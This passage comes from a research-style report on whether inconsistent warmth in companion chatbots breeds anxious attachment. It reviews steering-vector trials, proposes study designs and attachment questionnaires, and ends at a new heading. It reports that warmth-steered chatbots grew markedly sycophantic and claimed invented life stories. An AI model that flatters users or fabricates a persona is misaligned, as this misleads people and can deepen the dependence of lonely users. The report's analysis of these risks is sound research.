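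Two histories out of 114 is 1.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 6%. That doesn't show that anxiety is rare among committed users. Among participants with usable timestamps, half had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. A history that short can't show whether someone checks on a companion every morning for a month, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss compulsive return for this reason. The code for distress also combines grief and fear, so its 27 instances don't separate loss from anxiety.

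### Why a return is closer to intermittent care

When Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023 and later restored it, users learned that the old warmth could disappear overnight and could also come back, so they could no longer rely on either state. A permanent removal would still have been painful, but users would then have known their companion's limits. With less reason to keep hoping, they could eventually have stopped checking whether the warmth had returned.

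By bringing back the old versions, the companies also rewarded protest. Kuyda's announcement cited stories from users who had been hurt, and OpenAI said it brought GPT-4o back after feedback from subscribers. Attachment theory predicts that people keep making stronger bids for comfort because some of them work, and some of these did. But users were appealing to a company, so they could learn to campaign on Reddit without learning to plead with the bot.

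One removal and one return are still only two changes, closer to the macaques' alternating two-week periods than to a caregiver who changes from hour to hour. Butterworth's glimpses of the old Lily Rose suggest faster variation, but they are one man's account, and he was looking hard for them.

ChatGPT's switching of models within a conversation could come closest to erratic care, because it happens message by message and is triggered by messages in which people seek comfort. Whether it does depends on how reliably the system detects those messages. Suppose a rater scores the user's chosen model at 8 out of 10 for warmth and the stricter model at 5, and the system sends a random share $q$ of equally distressed messages to the stricter model. The average warmth of the replies is then $8 - 3q$, and the variance is $9q(1-q)$.

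| Distressed messages caught | Average warmth of replies | Variance among replies to the same kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 0.81 |
| All | 5.0 | 0 |

The scores are invented, and the stricter model might not be colder. Turley said it was built to handle emotional moments "with extra care". If it is colder, the system is most erratic when it sends half of the emotional messages to that model. Sending all of them would make the system consistent, but it would turn colder whenever the user was upset, like the rebuffing caregivers whose infants become avoidant. Users might then learn to keep emotional words out of their messages, which would be a bad result for a safety feature. Turley's statement doesn't include a figure for how often the system treats similar messages differently.

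OpenAI said that complaints from GPT-4o users about warmth had shaped two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after retiring GPT-4o. Someone who had moved a companion from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 would have lost it twice in a month, and could expect a third change even if they were not an anxious person.

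## The British trials of warmer and colder chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised British trials in which researchers set how warm each participant's chatbot would be. The trials are good evidence about how the level of warmth affects attachment. When Replika and OpenAI changed their products, by contrast, no researcher decided which users would get the new version, so it is hard to tell how those users would have felt without the change. The trials provide little evidence about inconsistency, because each participant's chatbot stayed at one setting throughout.

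### Setting warmth with a number

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces each word. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the replies in a chosen direction. If $a$ stands for the activations and $v$ for the vector, the next layer receives

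$$a' = a + \lambda v.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how strongly, and in which direction, the vector pushes the model. A value of +1 adds the vector once, −1 subtracts it once, and 0 leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues built about 16,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply encouraged a relationship with the user and the other was distant. At each training step, the software randomly added or subtracted the vector, then adjusted it so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant reply more likely. They chose a version that is applied at the 31st layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights Meta had made public.

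Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of them. The researchers simulated users who asked partway through a conversation for a close friend or for something more like a tool. Models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered model shifted about as much as the instructed ones, so participants at $\lambda = 0$ may have had a less consistent chatbot than everyone else.

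Steering also changed more than warmth. In relationship-seeking replies, the chatbot joked more, expressed simulated emotions, claimed lived experiences and gradually disclosed more about its supposed self. It was also more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Average sycophancy rose from 37% at $\lambda = -1.5$ to 89% at $\lambda = +1.5$, a slightly wider range than the trials used. Someone who grew fond of a warm model may therefore have been responding to the flattery or the invented life story.

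### Four weeks of scheduled conversations

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), with about 400 people at each. They also randomised whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy debates, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 91% of those who started reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between groups.

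| When | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| After every conversation | How likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was |
| Every Friday | Separation distress, feeling understood, reliance on the chatbot, comfort in sharing personal thoughts |
| Start and end of the month | Depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness, social connection, interest in AI companionship |
| After the last session | Whether the participant chose to say goodbye |

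Another 1,506 adults had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, and about 87% returned for a follow-up survey about a month later. Assignment to the two trials was not random, so comparisons between one conversation and a month of conversations are less reliable than comparisons between chatbot settings.

The next table compares everyone at a positive setting with everyone at a negative one. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

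| Outcome | Difference (relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding) | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | The difference stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week overall, and faster at higher settings |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week overall, and faster at higher settings |
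| Interest in future AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

Separation distress and most other outcomes peaked at a warmth setting of around $\lambda = 0.5$ and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at 0.28, not far below the setting with the largest effects.

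Participants found the relationship-seeking models less engaging as the weeks passed, yet were sadder when the conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they like less and less. The thrill normally fades in human relationships too, but people usually come to feel known by each other. Participants in the trial felt less known as time went on.

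However, participants may have grown sadder because the conversations were ending for good, not because they were becoming steadily more attached. The Friday statement was "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." The fourth Friday marked the permanent end of the conversations, and Kirk and colleagues report that this last week drove the increase. The faster rise at higher settings was also only just significant (p = 0.045).

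The researchers then checked whether each participant's liking and separation distress had risen or fallen over the month. In 23% of people, liking fell while distress rose, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, that implies rates of roughly 25% with relationship-seeking models and 21% with relationship-avoiding ones. The pattern probably isn't a very specific sign of dependency, since it appeared in about a fifth of people talking to a deliberately distant chatbot. The classification also ignores the size of the changes, so a tiny drop in liking and a tiny rise in distress would count.

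The warmer models brought no measurable benefit to participants' mental or social health over the month. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, the difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval ±0.05), which rules out all but very small effects over four weeks. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm model, but this boost also shrank. Those who discussed emotional topics ended the month with marginally worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy.

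### What a fixed setting can't show

Kirk and colleagues compared steadily cool chatbots with steadily warm ones, like two of the three invented bots from the start of this report. They had no group using an erratic bot, so their results would look the same whether inconsistent warmth is harmless or very damaging.

Participants found the cool, relationship-avoiding chatbots slightly more engaging with each session, and their sadness at the end of the week did not fade. Attachment researchers associate steady rebuffs with avoidance, so one might have expected participants to lose interest. They may have stayed because they earned £12 an hour and could miss only one session a week, but that doesn't explain why they came to like the chatbots more. If an update makes a companion permanently cooler, some users may get used to it.

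The memory condition is relevant to another suspected cause of inconsistency, a chatbot forgetting its user. Participants easily noticed whether their chatbot remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without it, but the feature made little difference to most outcomes. These results don't rule out harm from lost memory, because participants without the feature never had a chatbot that remembered them and then forgot, as may have happened to the man with the sick father on Tuesday.

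In addition, the outcome was separation distress, which securely attached people also feel. None of the seven Friday statements was about worrying that the chatbot would leave or stop caring. The closest to seeking reassurance was about wishing to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions. Participants had little reason to worry about being left or no longer cared for, because the next conversation was already scheduled and the chatbot would be much the same.

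At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye in unpaid time. 44% accepted. Their average separation distress was 66, compared with 36 for those who left straight away. Politeness must explain some of the goodbyes, but people were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session.

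People said goodbye most often to moderately warm models, but the rate was also raised at the coldest setting. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% at the other settings. Perhaps they had hoped for some warmth at the end and were disappointed. If so, people can want warmth from a companion that has never shown any, but this is a guess based on a small group who had chosen to say goodbye.

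### Dependence and habit in two other trials

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The engaging voice is roughly comparable to a higher $\lambda$. Each participant again kept the same version throughout.

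Fang and colleagues' trial measured emotional dependence on AI, loneliness, socialising with real people and problematic use. None differed significantly between the assigned conditions. Emotional dependence was the closest measure to attachment, but a person can rely heavily on a bot without feeling insecure about it. Participants who chose to spend longer with the chatbot had worse outcomes, but loneliness may well have led some of them to chat more.

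In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play the New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, when participants were no longer being paid to do either activity, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the Replika group, 14 people (22%) had chatted again since the trial, while 40 (62%) in the word-game group had played again. Six people were still chatting and 26 were still playing.

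This is good evidence that the average person doesn't get into the habit of using a companion bot within three weeks. It is also a reason for caution about the increased interest in AI companionship that Kirk and colleagues found, since saying that one might seek out a companion takes less effort than opening the app. But Guingrich and Graziano measured habit, and people can use an app every day without being anxious about whether it cares about them. The six people still chatting could also have been very attached. Unlike most real users, the participants hadn't gone looking for a companion.

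Attachment and dependence can also diverge in the data. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people used a chatbot daily for social and emotional conversation, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. Attachment to the chatbot rose significantly among the daily users, but dependency on it did not.

### Designing a trial of inconsistency

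As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly varies how consistent a chatbot's warmth is. *Tailored to you* (2026), a more recent controlled experiment over repeated conversations, compared forms of personalisation. The steering vector makes a trial of consistency fairly easy to build, since $\lambda$ can change between conversations.

The simplest version has three groups. Participants rate their mood before each conversation, as some of Kirk's participants did, and the software then sets $\lambda$.

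| Group | Setting when the participant is distressed | Setting at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Erratic | −0.5 or +1, by coin toss | −0.5 or +1, by coin toss |
| Fitting | +1 | −0.5 |

Comparing the steady and erratic groups would test the companion-bot hypothesis most directly. Distressed participants would get the same average setting in both groups, but only those in the steady group could rely on getting it each time. If the erratic group didn't become more worried about its bot, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

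The fitting group's chatbot changes as much as the erratic group's, but for a reason the participant can learn. If both groups became equally anxious, change itself would seem unsettling, and designers would have a reason to vary a bot's tone less. If only the erratic group became anxious, the problem would be the lack of contingency, as Ainsworth's observations suggest.

The averages match only if participants are distressed in half of their conversations. If they are distressed in one out of ten, the fitting group's average is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.35$, which makes its chatbot much colder than the other two groups'. Psychologists of learning solve this problem with a yoked control, in which each person in the erratic group gets the settings of a partner in the fitting group, in shuffled order. Both then have the same number of warm and cold conversations, but the warmth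 follows distress only for the partner in the fitting group. The steady group's setting would have to match the same average, which a short pilot study could estimate.

Even with this matching, participants in the fitting group get more warmth when upset, so a difference between them and the erratic group could come from better comfort in bad moments rather than greater predictability. A fourth group, always at +1, would help, because its distressed participants would get the same warmth as those in the fitting group.

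Other parts of the design should differ from the British trials. Participants need to be able to open the chatbot whenever they like, because people can't seek reassurance from something that is available for only ten minutes a day. The number of extra visits would then be an outcome that the trial measures, which avoids the difficulty Fang and colleagues had with voluntary use. Every week, participants should complete a questionnaire about their anxiety towards this particular bot. They should also complete one about their general attachment style before the trial and again some months after it. Raters would also have to check the transcripts to confirm that the warmth varied as planned.

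Researchers should measure general attachment anxiety beforehand for another reason. Guingrich and Graziano cite research in which it was a better predictor than loneliness of how much people see human qualities in objects. By balancing the groups on this trait, researchers could find out whether an erratic bot mainly troubles people who were already anxious or troubles secure people more, as the findings on couples' satisfaction hinted.

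The trial would have to be large. The confidence intervals for Kirk's Friday measures imply a standard deviation of roughly 25 points. If scores on a scale of bot-specific anxiety varied as much, researchers would need about 270 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference, and about 1,090 per group for a three-point difference. Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people at each setting. A trial with three or four groups of that size could detect an effect as large as their separation-distress result, but might well miss an effect half that size.

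### Why equal average warmth is not enough

Because the relationship between warmth and attachment is curved, giving the steady and erratic groups the same average $\lambda$ can produce a difference in attachment between them even when inconsistency has no effect of its own.

Suppose that attachment on a 100-point scale follows the invented formula

$$\text{attachment} = 40 + 6\lambda - 4\lambda^2.$$

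A steady setting of 0.25 gives an attachment score of $40 + 1.5 - 0.25 = 41.25$. A chatbot that alternates between −0.5 and +1 has the same average setting, but its cold conversations give 36 and its warm ones 42, so its participants average 39. They score 2.25 points lower, even though the formula has no term for inconsistency, because the cold conversations lower attachment more than the warm ones raise it.

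For any curve of this kind, the gap equals the coefficient of the squared term times the variance of $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb{E}[40 + 6\lambda - 4\lambda^2] = 40 + 6\bar\lambda - 4\bar\lambda^2 - 4\,\mathrm{Var}(\lambda).$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the average setting. Mathematicians know this as a case of Jensen's inequality.

| Erratic settings | Average setting | Variance | Steady group's attachment | Erratic group's attachment | Gap |
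|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 41.25 | 41.00 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 and +0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 41.25 | 40.25 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 and +1 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 41.25 | 39.00 | 2.25 |

The trap can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. If inconsistency raised attachment by 2.25 points, the groups in the last row would have identical scores, and the researchers would report that inconsistency made no difference. Anxiety about the bot could follow a different curve from attachment, perhaps one that bends the other way, in which case the erratic group would look more anxious simply because of the curve's shape.

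A narrower range of settings shrinks the problem, but it also makes the inconsistency harder for participants to notice. A better remedy is to add two steady groups, one at each of the erratic group's settings. With the invented formula, the group always at −0.5 would average 36 and the group always at +1 would average 42. If inconsistency has no effect, the erratic group should average 39, the midpoint. Researchers would compare the erratic group's average with that midpoint instead of with the score at 0.25. They wouldn't need to know the shape of the curve, which is useful because Kirk and colleagues needed a cubic term to fit several of their curves.

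This remedy assumes that each conversation adds its own effect independently. Someone who has talked only to a cold chatbot may have stopped minding the coldness, as Kirk's participants apparently did, whereas someone who had a warm conversation yesterday will feel the contrast. The result should include the effect of that contrast, because it is arguably part of what people mean by the harm of inconsistency. But a departure from 39 could then reflect disappointment, and only the questions about worry would show whether participants had become anxious.

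### Ethics and stopping rules

The trial would deliberately expose people to something the researchers suspect is harmful. Kirk and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. They gave participants a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, weekly information about their topic, and a long debriefing at the end with advice on relationships with AI. Participants used the button only for technical faults, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. These results are reassuring about four weeks with a steady chatbot, but they don't show whether an erratic one would be safe.

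The trial should recruit adults who don't already have a companion bot and exclude anyone who is severely depressed or has recently harmed themselves. Messages about self-harm should get the same careful reply in every group. The trial then couldn't test De Freitas's suggestion about bad replies in a crisis, but no one should be randomised to receive those. The last conversation should be warm for everybody, given how some people felt after saying goodbye to the coldest model.

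Consent is harder, because participants who know that the chatbot's tone will change at random have an innocent explanation for every cold reply, which real users often lack. Researchers could tell everyone that the chatbot's style might vary, then explain the full design afterwards. Even that warning would probably weaken the effect, so a null result would be less convincing than a positive one.

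A stopping rule for individuals could use a short depression and anxiety questionnaire, like the one in the British trials, given weekly. Anyone whose score rose past a set threshold would move to a steady, moderately warm chatbot and be offered support. If the erratic bot distresses people, these transfers would remove the most distressed people from its group and make the bot look less harmful than it is. The researchers should therefore analyse everyone in the group to which they were first assigned and count each transfer as an outcome.

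An independent board should also compare whole groups during the trial and be able to end it. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If the board checked five times and stopped at any difference with $p < 0.05$, it would stop a harmless trial about 14% of the time. Trials of medicines usually require stronger evidence to stop at the early checks. The board could reasonably accept more false alarms in this trial, because losing information is better than risking harm to people by stopping too late.

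Researchers could also run the experiment without making anyone's chatbot worse. A company whose companion bot already varies in warmth could randomly give some users a steadier version with the same average warmth, and compare their anxiety with that of users who keep the existing one. The company would only have to change the bot's settings. Researchers would need its cooperation, and the effect could be small if the existing bot turned out to be fairly steady.

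## Questionnaires for anxious attachment to an AI

A trial of whether a bot's inconsistent warmth fosters anxious attachment would need a questionnaire that can measure anxiety about that particular bot. Psychologists have had good questionnaires on anxiety in human relationships since the 1990s, and two research groups have recently published questionnaires on AI. The AI questionnaire that comes closest to measuring anxiety about a particular bot covers wanting affection but not the fear of losing it.

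### Questionnaires about people

The standard adult measure is the Experiences in Close Relationships scale, which Kelly Brennan, Catherine Clark and Phillip Shaver published in 1998. People rate their agreement with statements about romantic partners from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and get separate average scores for anxiety and avoidance. Many researchers now use a 12-item short form, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) print in full in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* The short form's six anxiety statements cover fear of abandonment, a need for reassurance, and frustration when a partner isn't available.

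In 2011 Chris Fraley and colleagues published a version that asks about one relationship at a time, so the same person can have one score for a mother and another for a partner. A researcher could add a companion bot to the list. Suppose a married nurse has talked to a bot every night for a year, during which it has changed character three times. Her answers to three such statements might look like this:

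| Statement | Partners in general | Her husband | The bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| I worry about being abandoned | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| I need a lot of reassurance | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| I worry that I care more than they do | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 |

A researcher who used only the general questionnaire would record the woman as secure both before and after the updates. Conversely, someone who worries about every human partner might be relaxed about a bot that answers at three in the morning.

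### A scale made from partner and pet questionnaires

The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale is the closest thing to a questionnaire for anxious attachment to bots. *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships* (Yang and Oshio, 2025) describes how the two psychologists at Waseda University developed it. They recruited young Chinese adults through a social networking app in April and May 2024.

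They began by asking 56 people whether AI did what an attachment figure does. Two questions covered each of three functions, and anyone who chose AI for either question was counted as using it for that function. By this rule, 43 people (77%) used AI as a safe haven, and 42 of them qualified by saying they would count on AI for advice. Only 11 wanted to be with AI when they were upset or down. The advice question is poor evidence of attachment because people also seek advice on practical matters, such as tax forms.

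The paper's 75% figure for a secure base doesn't match its table, where 22 of the 56 people said they could always count on AI and 9 said they would tell it good news first. At most 31 people, or 55%, can have chosen either. When Waseda University announced the scale, it reported that nearly 75% turned to AI for advice and 39% saw it as a dependable presence. Both of those figures come from this small pilot.

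Next, 63 other people rated 20 statements about AI. Yang and Oshio had adapted some statements from the partner questionnaires and some from a questionnaire for pet owners, and had based others on participants' descriptions of how they felt when using AI. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements, called factors, whose ratings rise and fall together. A statement's loading on a factor shows how closely it follows that group. They kept the statements that loaded above 0.40 on only one factor.

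Seven of the 20 statements remained, four for anxiety and three for avoidance. None of the seven came from the participants' own descriptions, which had suggested statements such as being worried about becoming dependent on AI. A sample of 63 people can be enough to show that there are two factors, but it is small for selecting statements, and another sample of that size might well have led to a different selection.

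In the main study, 242 people completed the scale. The two-factor structure fitted their answers well, but reliability was weaker. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a scale's statements agree with one another, was .90 for anxiety in the pilot but .69 in the main study. Scores a month apart also correlated at .69.

Those figures limit what the scale can show about one person. Anxiety scores had a standard deviation of 1.26, so the typical error in a single score is about

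$$1.26 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.69} = 0.70 \text{ points}.$$

The difference between two scores contains two such errors, so its typical error is $0.70 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.99$. One person's score would have to move by about 1.9 points before a researcher could be 95% confident that anything had changed. That is a large change on a seven-point scale where the average was 2.26. Group averages are much more precise, so the scale's reliability would be less of a problem in a large trial.

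### Wanting affection and fearing its loss

The content of the four anxiety statements is a bigger problem. Yang and Oshio define attachment anxiety towards AI as including a fear of inadequate responses, but none of the statements mentions fear. People who score high say they need shows of affection from AI to feel accepted, often ask it to express intimacy and commitment, often ask it to show more feeling, and often wish its feelings for them were as strong as theirs for it.

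They left out abandonment, arguing that an AI is always available and cannot choose to withdraw, so users have no need to worry that it will leave. Many ChatGPT users would probably have agreed in the spring of 2024. Replika's users had learned otherwise a year earlier, and GPT-4o's users did in August 2025, three months after the paper came out.

The scale could therefore overestimate anxiety in some users and underestimate it in others. A contented Replika user who enjoys romantic roleplay may score high for often asking for intimacy and commitment, despite getting both and never worrying. The nurse would score low if she never asked her bot for affection, even if she opened the app each morning dreading that it had changed again.

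A better questionnaire could keep the worry statements from the single-relationship scale and add a few about inconsistency, such as "I worry that it will be different next time" and "When it is cold, I wonder whether it is losing interest in me." A separate statement should cover worry that the company will change the bot, because a user can distrust OpenAI without doubting the companion. Researchers would have to test all of these statements on people who use companions. They would also have to test any English version of the existing scale, since Yang and Oshio validated only the Chinese one.

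Anxiety towards AI and anxiety towards people correlated at only .17 in the main study. Correcting for the unreliability of both measures raises this to about .23, which means they share about 5% of their variance. So the nurse's combination of scores may not be rare, although the correlation could be low partly because one scale covers worry and the other mostly covers wanting affection.

A second questionnaire, the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, comes from five studies of 1,259 people in Singapore and the US. In *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026) report that people with higher scores tended to be lonelier and more anxiously attached, but also to have higher positive wellbeing. These results concern the strength of people's attachment to AI rather than how anxious that attachment is.

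### Anxious people and chatbots

Most surveys on the subject measure people's anxiety about human partners and then ask about their feelings towards a chatbot. *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* (Petrova, 2025) describes a survey of 504 Chinese adults by Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang. Those higher in attachment anxiety reported stronger emotional attachment to the AI and more problematic use, such as trying and failing to cut back. But anxiety was not significantly related to problematic use among people who seldom saw AI as human.

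Wang and colleagues found a similar link among 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25. Attachment anxiety correlated at .40 with emotional engagement, which covered feeling understood by ChatGPT, feeling relief after discussing personal matters with it, and finding it easier to confide in than people. Users with higher attachment anxiety also trusted ChatGPT's information more, but they were not significantly more worried about relying on it.

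The same researchers had usable chat histories from 105 people. The more anxious people used more emotional words ($r = .31$), and one user in the most anxious quarter asked ChatGPT, "Can you please love me?" But most of the messages sampled from that quarter were about homework and technical problems. Anxiety had almost no relation to how many messages people sent ($r = .05$), though the confidence interval, from about −.14 to .24, allows for a small link. Yang and Oshio had expected people with more anxiety towards AI to use it more often, but found no relation ($r = -.03$). Anxious people seem to feel more in their conversations without having many more of them, so a company that looked only for heavy users would miss many anxious users.

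Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 active companion users, recruited mainly from Replika communities. They asked whether lonelier users felt closer to their companion, and whether the answer depended on attachment style. Among the 50 or so users who were anxious but not avoidant, the link between loneliness and closeness was weak and not statistically significant. It was still significantly different from the link among secure users, who if anything felt less close when they were lonelier. Users who were both anxious and avoidant did feel closer when lonelier. (The paper calls them ambivalent, but they are not the adult equivalent of ambivalent infants.)

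These mixed results are compatible with the other surveys because Ciriello and colleagues tested a different question. Anxious users could feel very close to their companions whether or not they were lonely. The researchers had also predicted that anxious users' engagement would fluctuate more, because anxious people are sensitive to inconsistency. If so, some anxious users would answer a single questionnaire on a day when they felt close to their companion and others on a day when they felt distant, which would weaken any measured link.

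### Which came first

None of these surveys can show whether bots make people anxious or anxious people choose bots. In the invented figures below, 200 people out of 1,000 take up a companion bot. In the first scenario, the bot has no effect, but anxious people are more likely to want one. In the second, anxious people are no more likely than others to take up a bot, but using it makes 50 people anxious.

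| | Future users anxious beforehand | Others anxious beforehand | Users anxious at the survey | Others anxious at the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious people choose bots | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Bots make people anxious | 30 of 200 (15%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

A survey taken afterwards gives the same result in both cases, however many people answer it. In Heng and Zhang's statistical model, anxiety leads to emotional attachment, which leads to problematic use, but their data would also fit a different order.

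Measuring anxiety before people start would distinguish between these two explanations, but it would not rule out a third. A breakup can both make someone anxious and lead them to use a chatbot. One of the anxious ChatGPT users wrote about missing an ex and being unable to sleep. Someone like that would look secure in March and anxious in June, even if the companion bot they started using in between hadn't caused the change.

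### Following the same people

Researchers could learn more by questioning the same users every week and separating two comparisons that a single survey mixes together. They could test whether users with erratic bots worry more than users with steady ones, and whether a user worries more in weeks when their bot is more erratic than usual.

Let $x_{it}$ be the number of unexplained cold replies that user $i$ gets in week $t$, and $y_{it}$ that user's worry about the bot. If $\bar{x}_i$ is the user's average number of cold replies, a standard model is

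$$y_{it} = a + b\,\bar{x}_i + w\,(x_{it} - \bar{x}_i) + u_i + e_{it}.$$

Here $b$ measures the difference between people, and $w$ measures the difference between a person's own good and bad weeks. The term $u_i$ is the user's lasting tendency to worry, $e_{it}$ is everything else that varies from week to week, and $a$ is the baseline. Two invented users show why it matters to separate $b$ from $w$.

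| User | Cold replies in weeks 1, 2, 3 | Worry, if the weeks make no difference | Worry, if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ben | 5, 6, 7 | 6, 6, 6 | 5, 6, 7 |

In the third column, neither user's worry changes, so $w = 0$. But a researcher who pooled all six weeks would find a correlation of .93 between cold replies and worry, entirely because Ben receives more cold replies and worries more. The companion-bot hypothesis predicts the pattern in the last column, where $w = 1$.

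A positive $w$ would not show whether the bot's replies affect the user's worry or the worry affects the replies. A worried user may write more desperate messages, which may trigger a safety filter and lead to colder replies. Researchers would therefore need to check whether Monday's replies predict Tuesday's worry better than Monday's worry predicts Tuesday's replies. Events such as breakups also vary from week to week, so the questionnaire should ask about them. Only random assignment would account for the events it missed.

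Existing longitudinal studies are sparser than this and measure other outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. More companion use predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. An article on an app company's website, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness also predicted later use. If anxiety behaves like loneliness, both scenarios in the earlier table could be partly true.

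The people who drop out may matter most to a study of inconsistency. Almost two thirds of the Character.AI users did not return for the second survey, and 108 of those who did had given up chatbots. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian study based on interviews with 25 Replika users over time, in which updates and glitches broke users' trust, caused grief and led to the end of the relationship. Researchers studying inconsistency therefore have to keep questioning people after they quit using the chatbot.

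Chat and app records could supplement the questionnaire. Message counts are a poor measure of anxiety, so researchers should count how often users check on the bot, test it or ask for reassurance, as an anxious user would be likely to do. Opening the app and leaving without a real conversation may be one such check. Any of these could be harmless on a given day, but an increase that follows a cold reply and persists once the bot is warm again would be a stronger sign of anxiety. Such records are sensitive. Wang and colleagues warn that a company that can identify users in need of reassurance could show them a paywall at that moment.

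### Are these bonds attachments at all?

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that they did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers compared what each study had measured with the four markers of attachment, which include seeking closeness and having a secure base. Liking a bot, using it often or finding it good company is not enough to show attachment.

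Their conclusion is only about what the studies established, so true attachments could still exist. The 12 studies are also not a complete set. The team no longer had its original search records and had to check and rebuild its list. That list stops at 2025, so it misses the 2026 analysis of posts about Replika and GPT-4o.

De Freitas argues that all four markers are already present. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises the argument and adds that there is reason to expect attachment because a bot, unlike a celebrity or a treasured object, gives answers that fit the person. But De Freitas draws the evidence for different markers from different groups, such as Replika users for closeness and teenagers for a safe haven, so it doesn't show that any one person has all four.

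Some of the markers could also be signs of addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, notes that researchers have read discomfort when AI is unavailable as a sign of an emotional bond. Addiction can cause similar discomfort, as it does in smokers without cigarettes. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. That result is consistent with either attachment or addiction.

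A study could decide between them by testing all four markers in the same users and comparing each user's companion with a substitute. The substitute would be an equally warm bot with a different name and personality. It would have access to the same notes about the user, so that it would not do worse simply because it had less information.

| Marker | Test | If the bond is an attachment | If it is a habit or a liking for support |
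|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking closeness | Offer both bots on ordinary days | The user keeps choosing the companion | The user soon uses either |
| Safe haven | Give the user a stressful task, then one of the bots at random | The companion calms the user more | Both calm the user equally |
| Separation distress | Make the companion unavailable for three days, with the substitute open | The user still misses the companion | The substitute relieves most of the distress |
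| Secure base | Tell the user before a hard, optional task whether the companion will be available afterwards | The user attempts more when it will be | It makes no difference |

The first test is the weakest because familiarity could explain why users prefer the companion on ordinary days. Neither habit nor addiction would make someone bolder, so the last test is the most informative. If users passed the first three tests but not the last, they might still dread losing the companion, as people dread losing a job, and a questionnaire about that dread would still be useful. But research on inconsistent parents would then be a poor guide to what makes the dread worse.

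## An audit of how steady a companion's warmth is

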